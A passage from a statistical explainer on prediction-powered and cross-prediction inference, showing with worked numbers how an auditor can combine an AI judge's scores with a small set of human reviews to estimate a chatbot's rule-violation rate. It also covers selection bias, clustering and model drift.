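The income example used census records of 377,575 people in California. The target was a coefficient in a regression of income on age and sex, and the trees predicted income from 17 variables. Data splitting used a fifth of the labels for training, which by itself raises the variance by about 25%. The predictions weren't good enough to make up for this, so the intervals were wider than those from the labels alone. Cross-prediction, with the same kind of trees and five folds, gave narrower intervals than either of the other methods. All three methods had about the right coverage on both datasets.

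Zrnic and Candès also used the deforestation data to test what happens without the safeguards. In one variant, they trained the model on all the labels, then used the same labels to correct for its errors, as if the model had been fixed in advance. The intervals were narrower than those of cross-prediction but covered the true value too rarely, though the shortfall was moderate and disappeared as n grew. Leaving out the correction altogether reduced coverage more.

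These comparisons may overstate the advantage over data splitting, because the researchers didn't search for the best split. The labelled samples were also larger than in many audits, and all the real datasets had features informative about the labels.

### When cross-prediction is worse than the labels alone

Plain cross-prediction gives the trained judges full weight, so it can be worse than ignoring them, just like PPI.

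The simulations of Zrnic and Candès include such failures. The true values had a variance of 4, and two features explained none, half or all of it. There were 10,000 unlabelled items. Cross-prediction trained boosted trees in ten folds, while data splitting trained them on half of the labels. With 100 labels, the lower and upper ends of the interval had these standard deviations:

| Variance explained by the features | Cross-prediction | PPI with data splitting | Labels only |
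|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.38 and 0.40 | 0.21 and 0.21 |
| Half | 0.18 and 0.19 | 0.28 and 0.27 | 0.19 and 0.19 |
| All | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.21 and 0.21 |

With useless features, cross-prediction was roughly like discarding 40 of the 100 labels. Even when the features explained half of the variance, its estimate of the mean varied about as much as the labels-only method's. For the 75th percentile in that setting, the lower end of its interval varied 27% more.

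A judge that knew the true relationship would have halved the variance of the estimated mean in the middle case. Trees trained on 90 labels also fit noise, which adds variance to the estimate. This cost is easiest to calculate for a judge that is a linear regression on d features. Suppose that the features follow a bell curve and explain a share R² of the variance, and that the unlabelled sample is unlimited. If each judge trains on m labels, then approximately

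Variance relative to labels only = (1 − R²) × (1 + d/(m − d − 2))

The first factor is the reduction from a perfectly trained judge, and the second is the cost of estimating d coefficients. With ten folds, m is 0.9n. For data splitting, the whole expression has to be multiplied by n/(n − m), because only n − m labels are left for the correction. With 50 features, the change in variance compared with labels only is:

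| Human labels (n) | Useless features, cross-prediction | Useless features, even split | R² = 0.5, cross-prediction | R² = 0.5, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +39% | +308% | −30% | +104% |
| 500 | +13% | +151% | −44% | +25% |
| 2,000 | +3% | +111% | −49% | +5% |

The loss from training in cross-prediction shrinks as n grows, while an even split always loses half of the labels. With 200 labels and 50 features, however, even cross-prediction is risky if the auditor doesn't know whether the features are useful. Using fewer features or starting from a pre-trained model would reduce the risk.

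### Tuned cross-prediction

The obvious remedy for a poor judge is to add the weight λ. Sifaou and Simeone (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems*, do this for general loss functions. For a mean, their estimator is

Tuned cross-prediction estimate = labels-only estimate + λ × (average of the K judges' mean score over the unlabelled items − average of the left-out scores over the labelled items)

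An item's left-out score is its score from the judge trained without that item. Setting the weight λ to 1 gives plain cross-prediction, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

The best weight in large samples is λ* from power tuning, with the average judge f̄ in place of a fixed judge. Sifaou and Simeone estimate the covariance and variance in λ* by bootstrapping the training, clip the estimated weight to between 0 and 1, and use it to compute the estimate.

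Their theorem gives the estimate's large-sample distribution, assuming that the judges are stable and that the estimated weight converges. They omit the proof, saying that it follows the proofs for PPI++ and cross-prediction. If the weight converges to λ*, or to its clipped value, the estimate of a mean has no larger variance in the limit than it would with labels alone. When there are several parameters, the variance of a single coefficient can still be larger than with labels alone, as with PPI++.

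Chen and colleagues analyze the same estimator for a mean, which they call cross-fitted PPI++. They show that, at a fixed weight, its variance is the same as if the average judge were a fixed judge, apart from an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. Their planning rule therefore carries over, with ρ as the correlation between the human labels and the average judge's scores. This result restores the comparison with using labels alone for an auditor who knows the best weight, but it does not cover the effect of estimating that weight. Chen and colleagues say that the behaviour of cross-fitting in small samples needs more study.

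Both guarantees are asymptotic for an additional reason that doesn't arise with a fixed judge, which is that the formula for λ* leaves out the noise from training. Even an auditor who knows λ* can therefore do worse at a given n than with labels alone. Suppose the 50 features in the earlier example explain 5% of the variance. The average judge then equals E[Y|X], so with an unlimited unlabelled sample λ* is 1, and the large-sample formula predicts a 5% reduction in variance. With 200 labels, however, that weight raises the variance by 32%.

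An estimated weight might do better here. All the bootstrap judges train on the same 200 labels, so their average keeps much of the noise. This makes the estimate of Var(f̄) too large, which shrinks the weight. The weight should be smaller, but neither theorem guarantees that it shrinks enough.

Sifaou and Simeone's simulations are encouraging. They used the same kind of data as Zrnic and Candès, with 10,000 unlabelled items, random forests trained in five folds, and 300 trials per setting. The comparison was by mean squared error:

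- When the features explained 25% of the variance, the tuned version was close to the labels-only estimate and better than plain cross-prediction.
- At 40%, it was better than both.
- At 75%, the tuned and plain versions were similar, and both were far better than labels only.

They write that tuning "guarantees the best performance under all settings", but this describes three simulated settings and is not a theorem.

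They also propose a version for neural networks that keeps retraining the judges while it fits the model of interest. In the training loss they give, each judge's loss averages over the whole labelled sample, including the judge's own fold, so the leakage that cross-prediction was designed to prevent can return. An engineer may accept that risk for better predictions, but an auditor can't rely on the usual confidence interval afterwards.

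### Double machine learning and the efficiency bound

Cross-prediction closely resembles cross-fitted AIPW, as Zrnic and Candès acknowledge. Causal-inference researchers often use cross-fitted AIPW as part of double machine learning (also called debiased machine learning), which Chernozhukov and colleagues described in 2018. This general approach uses flexible models to estimate functions, such as E[Y|X], that are needed only as intermediate steps. It then puts these estimates into an estimator that is insensitive to small errors in them, and uses cross-fitting to prevent leakage.

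A typical application is estimating the effect of a medical treatment that doctors did not assign at random. The researcher has to estimate two functions, the expected outcome for each patient and the probability that the patient receives the treatment. The remaining error in the final estimate depends on the product of the errors in these functions, and it is negligible if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This rate is slower than the usual n^(−1/2) but still hard to achieve with complex data.

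The auditor's problem is easier because the auditor chooses which answers to review, so the labelling probability is known and its error is zero. Lee and Kim show that, for a mean, the trained judge then only has to approach E[Y|X], however slowly. As with a fixed score, an error e = f − E[Y|X] affects the estimate only through the difference between its averages over the two samples. With cross-fitting, this difference is zero on average, and its size is proportional to the typical size of e divided by √n. As e shrinks toward zero, the difference becomes negligible compared with the standard error.

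Under this condition, cross-fitted AIPW reaches the efficiency bound. Like PPI, plain cross-prediction falls short of the bound because it averages the scores over only the unlabelled sample. The gap is negligible when unlabelled items are plentiful, and tuning removes it in large samples.

Lee and Kim describe their assumptions as milder than the stability condition of Zrnic and Candès, but this is true only of their proof that the estimate converges to θ, which requires just that the judge's errors stay bounded. For the interval, they require the judge to converge to E[Y|X]. With a fixed number of folds, a judge that converges to E[Y|X] is normally also stable, but a stable judge can converge to a different function. Stability is therefore the weaker requirement for a valid interval, and efficiency also requires convergence to E[Y|X].

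Cross-prediction can need many labels to get close to the bound. In the example with 50 informative features, the bound allows a 50% reduction in variance. Cross-prediction achieved a 30% reduction with 200 labels and needed about 2,000 to get close to 50%. An auditor with 200 reviews may therefore do better to train on a few informative inputs, such as an existing judge's score and the prompt type, as in recalibrated PPI.

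## How the labelled items must be chosen

Every guarantee so far assumes that the labelled answers are a random draw from the same pool as the unlabelled ones. Because only one answer in five breaks the rule, an auditor may be tempted to review flagged answers instead, which would turn up violations much faster.

Suppose the 10,000 unlabelled answers are still a random draw, but the auditor uses judge A's verdicts to pick the 200 answers for review, 100 flagged and 100 passed. Two thirds of the flagged answers and 5% of the passed ones are violations, so the reviewers find about 72 violations. The labels-only estimate is 36%, while the true rate is 20%.

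PPI overcorrects because false alarms occur only among flagged answers, which now make up half of the labelled sample instead of 24%. The average of Y − f is therefore −14 points instead of −4, and the PPI estimate is 24% − 14 points = 10%. PPI++ fits a weight of 0.81 and gives 15%. The 95% interval from PPI typically runs from 4% to 16%, and the one from PPI++ contains the true rate in only about half of audits. Collecting more reviews in the same way would shrink the intervals around the wrong values.

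### Equal chances for every item

Under uniform random labelling, every answer has the same chance of review, regardless of its content or the judge's score. Statisticians call the other labels missing completely at random. The estimate then stays unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, and Salerno and colleagues assume only that the judge's training was independent of the sample.

Using a random number generator to choose which items to label meets the condition. Labelling the first 200 answers of the day would violate it, because morning users may ask different questions from evening users.

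Song and colleagues suggest comparing the recorded features of the two samples, for example by their standardized mean differences. This would expose the selection above, since judge A flags 50% of one sample and 24% of the other. In a random sample of 200 reviews, the flagged share would have a standard error of only 3 points. But the auditor can't compare the human labels, because the unlabelled sample has none. Song and colleagues therefore advise researchers to justify the assumption by the study's design, not by a statistical test.

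### Known but unequal chances

An auditor who set the labelling probabilities can correct for them by weighting. The auditor first draws all n + N answers at random, then labels each one with a known probability π(x), which depends on recorded features x such as the verdict. Inverse-probability weighting gives each labelled answer the weight 1/π(x). In the example, a flagged answer was 3.2 times as likely to be reviewed as a passed one, so each reviewed answer that passed gets 3.2 times the weight of a flagged one. The weighted violation rate is 20%.

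Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, add a judge to this weighted average:

Estimate = weighted average of Y over the labelled items + λ × (average of f over all n + N items − weighted average of f over the labelled items)

The two averages in the bracket estimate the same quantity, so in large samples any λ gives the right answer. For a mean, their formula for the best one simplifies to

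λ = E[(1/π(x) − 1)(Y − θ)(f − E[f])] / E[(1/π(x) − 1)(f − E[f])²]

This is a regression slope in which items less likely to be reviewed count more. If all chances of review are equal, the factor 1/π(x) − 1 cancels and leaves the ordinary slope, which is (1 + r) times the weight on the PPI scale. For judge A the slope is 0.61 whatever the chances, because its two violation rates always lie on a line.

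The calculation takes four steps.

1. Compute the two weighted averages, dividing each weighted sum by the sum of the weights.
2. Estimate λ. The numerator needs human labels, so average it over the labelled items, with an additional weight of 1/π(x). The denominator can use all the scores.
3. Compute the estimate.
4. For each of the n + N items, compute D(Y − θ)/π(x) + λ(1 − D/π(x))(f − E[f]), where D is 1 for a labelled item and 0 otherwise, and θ, λ and E[f] are the estimates. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √(n + N).

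The method requires that the labelling probabilities are correct and stay away from 0 and 1, and that labels are assigned at random among answers with the same x. Zou and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the method's asymptotic variance is no larger than that of an estimate using the weighted labels without a judge.

Kluger and colleagues prove the same for regression coefficients. In their three regressions, they weight labelled items by 1/π(x) and unlabelled items by 1/(1 − π(x)), and they bootstrap the items together with their weights. Zou and colleagues point out that when items have unequal chances of being labelled, this method does not reach the efficiency bound even if the judge's scores are ideal, because the last regression uses only the unlabelled items.

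The weights also determine which answers the estimated violation rate describes. If staff have already removed the violations that reviewers found, the rate among unreviewed answers may matter more than the rate among all answers. To estimate that rate, Zou and colleagues weight the labelled items by (1 − π(x))/π(x), the odds against being labelled. Under uniform labelling, the two rates are the same.

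### Labelling where the judge is likely to be wrong

If unequal chances do no harm once the auditor corrects for them, the auditor can choose them to make the estimate more precise. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, propose sending reviewers the answers about which the judge is least certain. Their estimator averages f + D(Y − f)/π(x) over all items, which is AIPW with unequal chances. Its variance is

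Variance = [Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)²(1/π(x) − 1)]] / (n + N)

An answer with a 1% chance of review counts 100 times if the auditor draws it. This adds no variance if the judge is right about such answers, but every error there enters the variance with a factor of 99. The best π(x) is proportional to the square root of E[(Y − f)²|x], the judge's typical error on answers of that kind. Judge A is wrong about one in three flagged answers and one in 19 passed ones. The square roots are 0.58 and 0.23, so flagged answers should be 2.5 times as likely to be reviewed, and would make up 44% of the labelled sample. The auditor who took half of the labels from flagged answers was close to this design, and went wrong only by analysing the labels as a random sample.

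In practice, the auditor doesn't know the error rates and has to use a substitute. For yes/no labels, Zrnic and Candès take the probability p that the judge assigns to a violation and set the uncertainty to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. Suppose judge A correctly assigns 67% to every answer it flags, but assigns 1% to every answer it passes when 5% of those are violations. The uncertainties are 0.66 and 0.02, so 91% of the reviews go to flagged answers. The few passed answers that are reviewed then have very large weights.

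Zrnic and Candès protect against this by mixing the rule with uniform labelling. With an equal mixture, every answer has at least half the chance of being labelled that it would have under uniform labelling, so its weight is at most twice the uniform weight.

| Rule for choosing reviews | Share of reviews on flagged answers | Weighted labels without a judge | Judge A at full weight | Judge A with the best λ |
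|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 24% | 0% | −25% | −43% |
| True error rates | 44% | −18% | −39% | −50% |
| Reported confidence | 91% | +212% | +130% | +114% |
| Reported confidence, mixed equally with uniform | 58% | −12% | −34% | −44% |

(Change in variance compared with the same number of random reviews and no judge, for an unlimited unlabelled sample.)

Under the overconfident rule, the estimate with the best λ has a lower variance than the weighted-label estimate, as Zou and colleagues' theorem guarantees. But it is still more than twice as variable as an estimate from randomly chosen reviews that doesn't use the judge at all. The theorem compares two analyses of the same reviews, so it doesn't guarantee a low variance if the auditor chose those reviews badly.

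The estimator of Zrnic and Candès has no λ, so it can also do worse than the weighted labels. They report that active inference can save over 80% of the labels the classical method needs. The later paper *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can instead lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals.

An auditor without a ready-made judge can use a sequential version. The auditor goes through the answers one at a time, retraining the judge on the labels collected so far and updating the labelling probabilities. The judge that scores an answer has trained only on earlier ones, so an answer's label cannot affect its own prediction. For the interval to be valid, the judge and the labelling rule must stabilise as the number of answers grows. In this version, Zrnic and Candès mix the labelling rule equally with uniform labelling by default.

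### Measuring a classifier's error rates

An auditor may also want to know a classifier's true positive rate, the share of violations it catches. Random reviews are inefficient for this because only about 40 of 200 would be violations. Zou and colleagues estimate this rate, the false positive rate and the area under the curve (the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random acceptable answer). They compute each from the weighted human labels, then adjust it using the same quantity computed with a second model's predictions in place of the labels.

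They tested this on simulated datasets of 50,000 items, where the chance of a label ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the features. Over 2,500 repetitions, coverage was close to nominal and the standard errors were never larger than those from the weighted labels alone. Even random noise in place of predictions reduced the standard errors of the true and false positive rates, though not those of the mean or the area under the curve, because the adjustment also uses the classifier's own scores, which are available for every item. Each dataset had at least about 10,000 labels, so the simulations don't show how well the method would work in an audit with 200.

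The classifier under test can even supply the predictions for its own evaluation, unless it is a judge that gives only yes/no verdicts. If judge A's verdicts are used in place of the human labels, judge A catches 100% of "violations" in both samples, so the adjustment is zero. Its verdicts can help estimate the violation rate but not its own true positive rate. Zou and colleagues describe the same problem for a model's mean squared error, where the adjustment is zero whatever kind of score the model gives.

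### Unknown chances and double robustness

Auditors often inherit labels that someone else collected. If a support team reviewed whichever answers looked worrying, nobody knows how likely each answer was to be reviewed. The auditor can still estimate the violation rate if the team's choices depended only on recorded features, a condition called missing at random.

One way to do it is to model the labelling, by estimating π(x) from which answers have labels, and weight as before. The other is to model the outcome, by estimating the violation rate at each x from the labelled answers and averaging the predictions over the pool. In the example with judge A, the violation rates are 67% for flagged answers and 5% for passed ones, in both the labelled sample and the pool. Judge A flags 24% of the pool and passes 76%, so the estimated overall violation rate is 0.24 × 67% + 0.76 × 5% ≈ 20%. This works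 because only the verdict affected which answers were labelled.

PPI++ fails because it divides the labelled sample's covariance by the variance of all the scores, and oversampling flagged answers inflates only the covariance. Linear calibration divides by the variance of the labelled scores instead. It would give the correct slope of 0.61 and an estimate of 36% − 0.61 × 26 points, or about 20%, which is very close to the true rate.

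AIPW can combine a labelling model π̂(x) with an outcome model m(x). If both are fixed, its bias is

Bias = E[(π(x)/π̂(x) − 1)(E[Y|x] − m(x))]

The first factor is zero if the labelling model is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. The estimator therefore needs only one correct model, a property called double robustness. If both are slightly wrong, the errors multiply. For example, if no estimated probability is off by more than 20% and no predicted rate by more than 10 points, the bias is at most 2.5 points.

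PPI has neither safeguard. Song and colleagues explain that it amounts to AIPW with a constant labelling probability and the raw judge score as the outcome model. For judge A, the formula gives −8.7 points from flagged answers and −1.4 from passed ones, which add up to the 10-point error.

Zou and colleagues also allow for estimated probabilities, but they keep the judge's raw score, so their labelling model has to be right. Testa and colleagues (2025) estimate both the labelling model and a conditional mean. According to Song and colleagues, this method gives valid inference if either model is correct, and it allows the chance of a label to shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. It can also reach the efficiency bound. The drawback, according to Zou and colleagues, is that the conditional mean may be hard to learn from few labels, so simpler methods could still do better in a small audit.

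Whichever model the auditor relies on, the records must include, for every answer in the pool, each feature that influenced both which answers the team reviewed and their chance of being violations. If the team selected by verdict and prompt type, the auditor needs both. Every kind of answer must also have had some chance of review. If the team never read answers in Spanish, weighting cannot correct for their absence, and the auditor can use an outcome model only by assuming that they resemble the rest.

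### Selection on unrecorded causes

Reviewers can also bias a random sample by leaving some items unlabelled. Suppose they label every acceptable answer they receive but skip half of the violations because the content is distressing. The labels-only estimate then falls to 11%. PPI with judge A gives 17%, and weighting by the verdict or regressing on it gives 14%.

No analysis of these data could find the true rate, because a second pool with a different true rate would produce exactly the same labels and scores. In the second pool, the true rate is 14%, violations make up 50% of flagged answers and 2.7% of passed ones, and reviewers skip a third of the flagged answers and 2.6% of the passed ones, regardless of content. Weighting by the verdict gives the correct rate for this pool but is 6 points too low for the first.

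Song and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on housing data from 46,418 locations. They made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as other homes to be labelled, then estimated how price depends on income, night-time lights and road length. The labels-only regression, PPI, PPI++, two versions of cross-prediction and predict-then-debias were all biased. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger, and any estimate that matched the truth did so by chance.

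The auditor's best remedy is to take a random sample of the skipped answers and give them to reviewers who agree to finish them. This would show how the skipped answers differ from the rest. The auditor could instead change the target. *Imputation-Powered Inference* (Zhao and Candès, 2025) studies datasets in which whole blocks of variables are missing. When the gaps aren't random, it estimates quantities for the fully observed group only. This makes sense for patients whom doctors selected for extra tests. In the audit, it would mean reporting the 11% among answers that the reviewers chose to finish.

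### Answers from the same conversation

The usual standard errors also require the labelled items to be independent. Suppose the auditor draws 40 conversations at random and has reviewers label five answers in each. A user who gets one forbidden answer will often ask for more, so violations cluster within conversations. If any two labels from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the labels-only estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what the usual formula gives. The estimate is still unbiased, but a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 81% of the time.

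With a judge, the relevant correlation is between the values of Y − λf, and it may be lower if the judge captures what the answers in a conversation have in common. Kluger and colleagues give a version of their bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, here conversations, instead of single items. In cross-prediction, each conversation should likewise stay within one fold, so that the judge is not tested on conversations it was trained on. An auditor who draws 200 single answers from a pool of millions can mostly ignore the problem, because few of them will share a conversation.

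### A judge or chatbot that changes midway

The same judge must score both samples. Suppose judge A scores the labelled answers, and then its provider updates the underlying model, which raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The new version flags 28% of the unlabelled answers, but the correction is still −4 points, so PPI gives 24%, which is 4 points too high. A weight of 0.6 reduces the error to 2.4 points. The human labels are still valid, so the auditor only has to score the 200 labelled answers again with the new version.

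A change in the chatbot is harder to repair. Suppose the labelled answers come from an old version with a violation rate of 20%, while the unlabelled answers come from a new version with a rate of 10%. Judge A, with unchanged error rates, flags 17% of the new answers. PPI gives 17% − 4 points = 13%, and a weight of 0.6 gives 16%. The correction should now be −7 points, because with fewer violations the judge misses fewer and raises more false alarms.

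If the judge does catch 80% of the new violations and flag 10% of the new acceptable answers, the auditor can solve for the violation rate: (17 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 10%. Statisticians call this situation label shift, and Song and colleagues note that the original PPI paper considered it. But a new version of a chatbot may well break the rule in new ways that the judge is worse at spotting, and only human labels of the new answers would reveal that.
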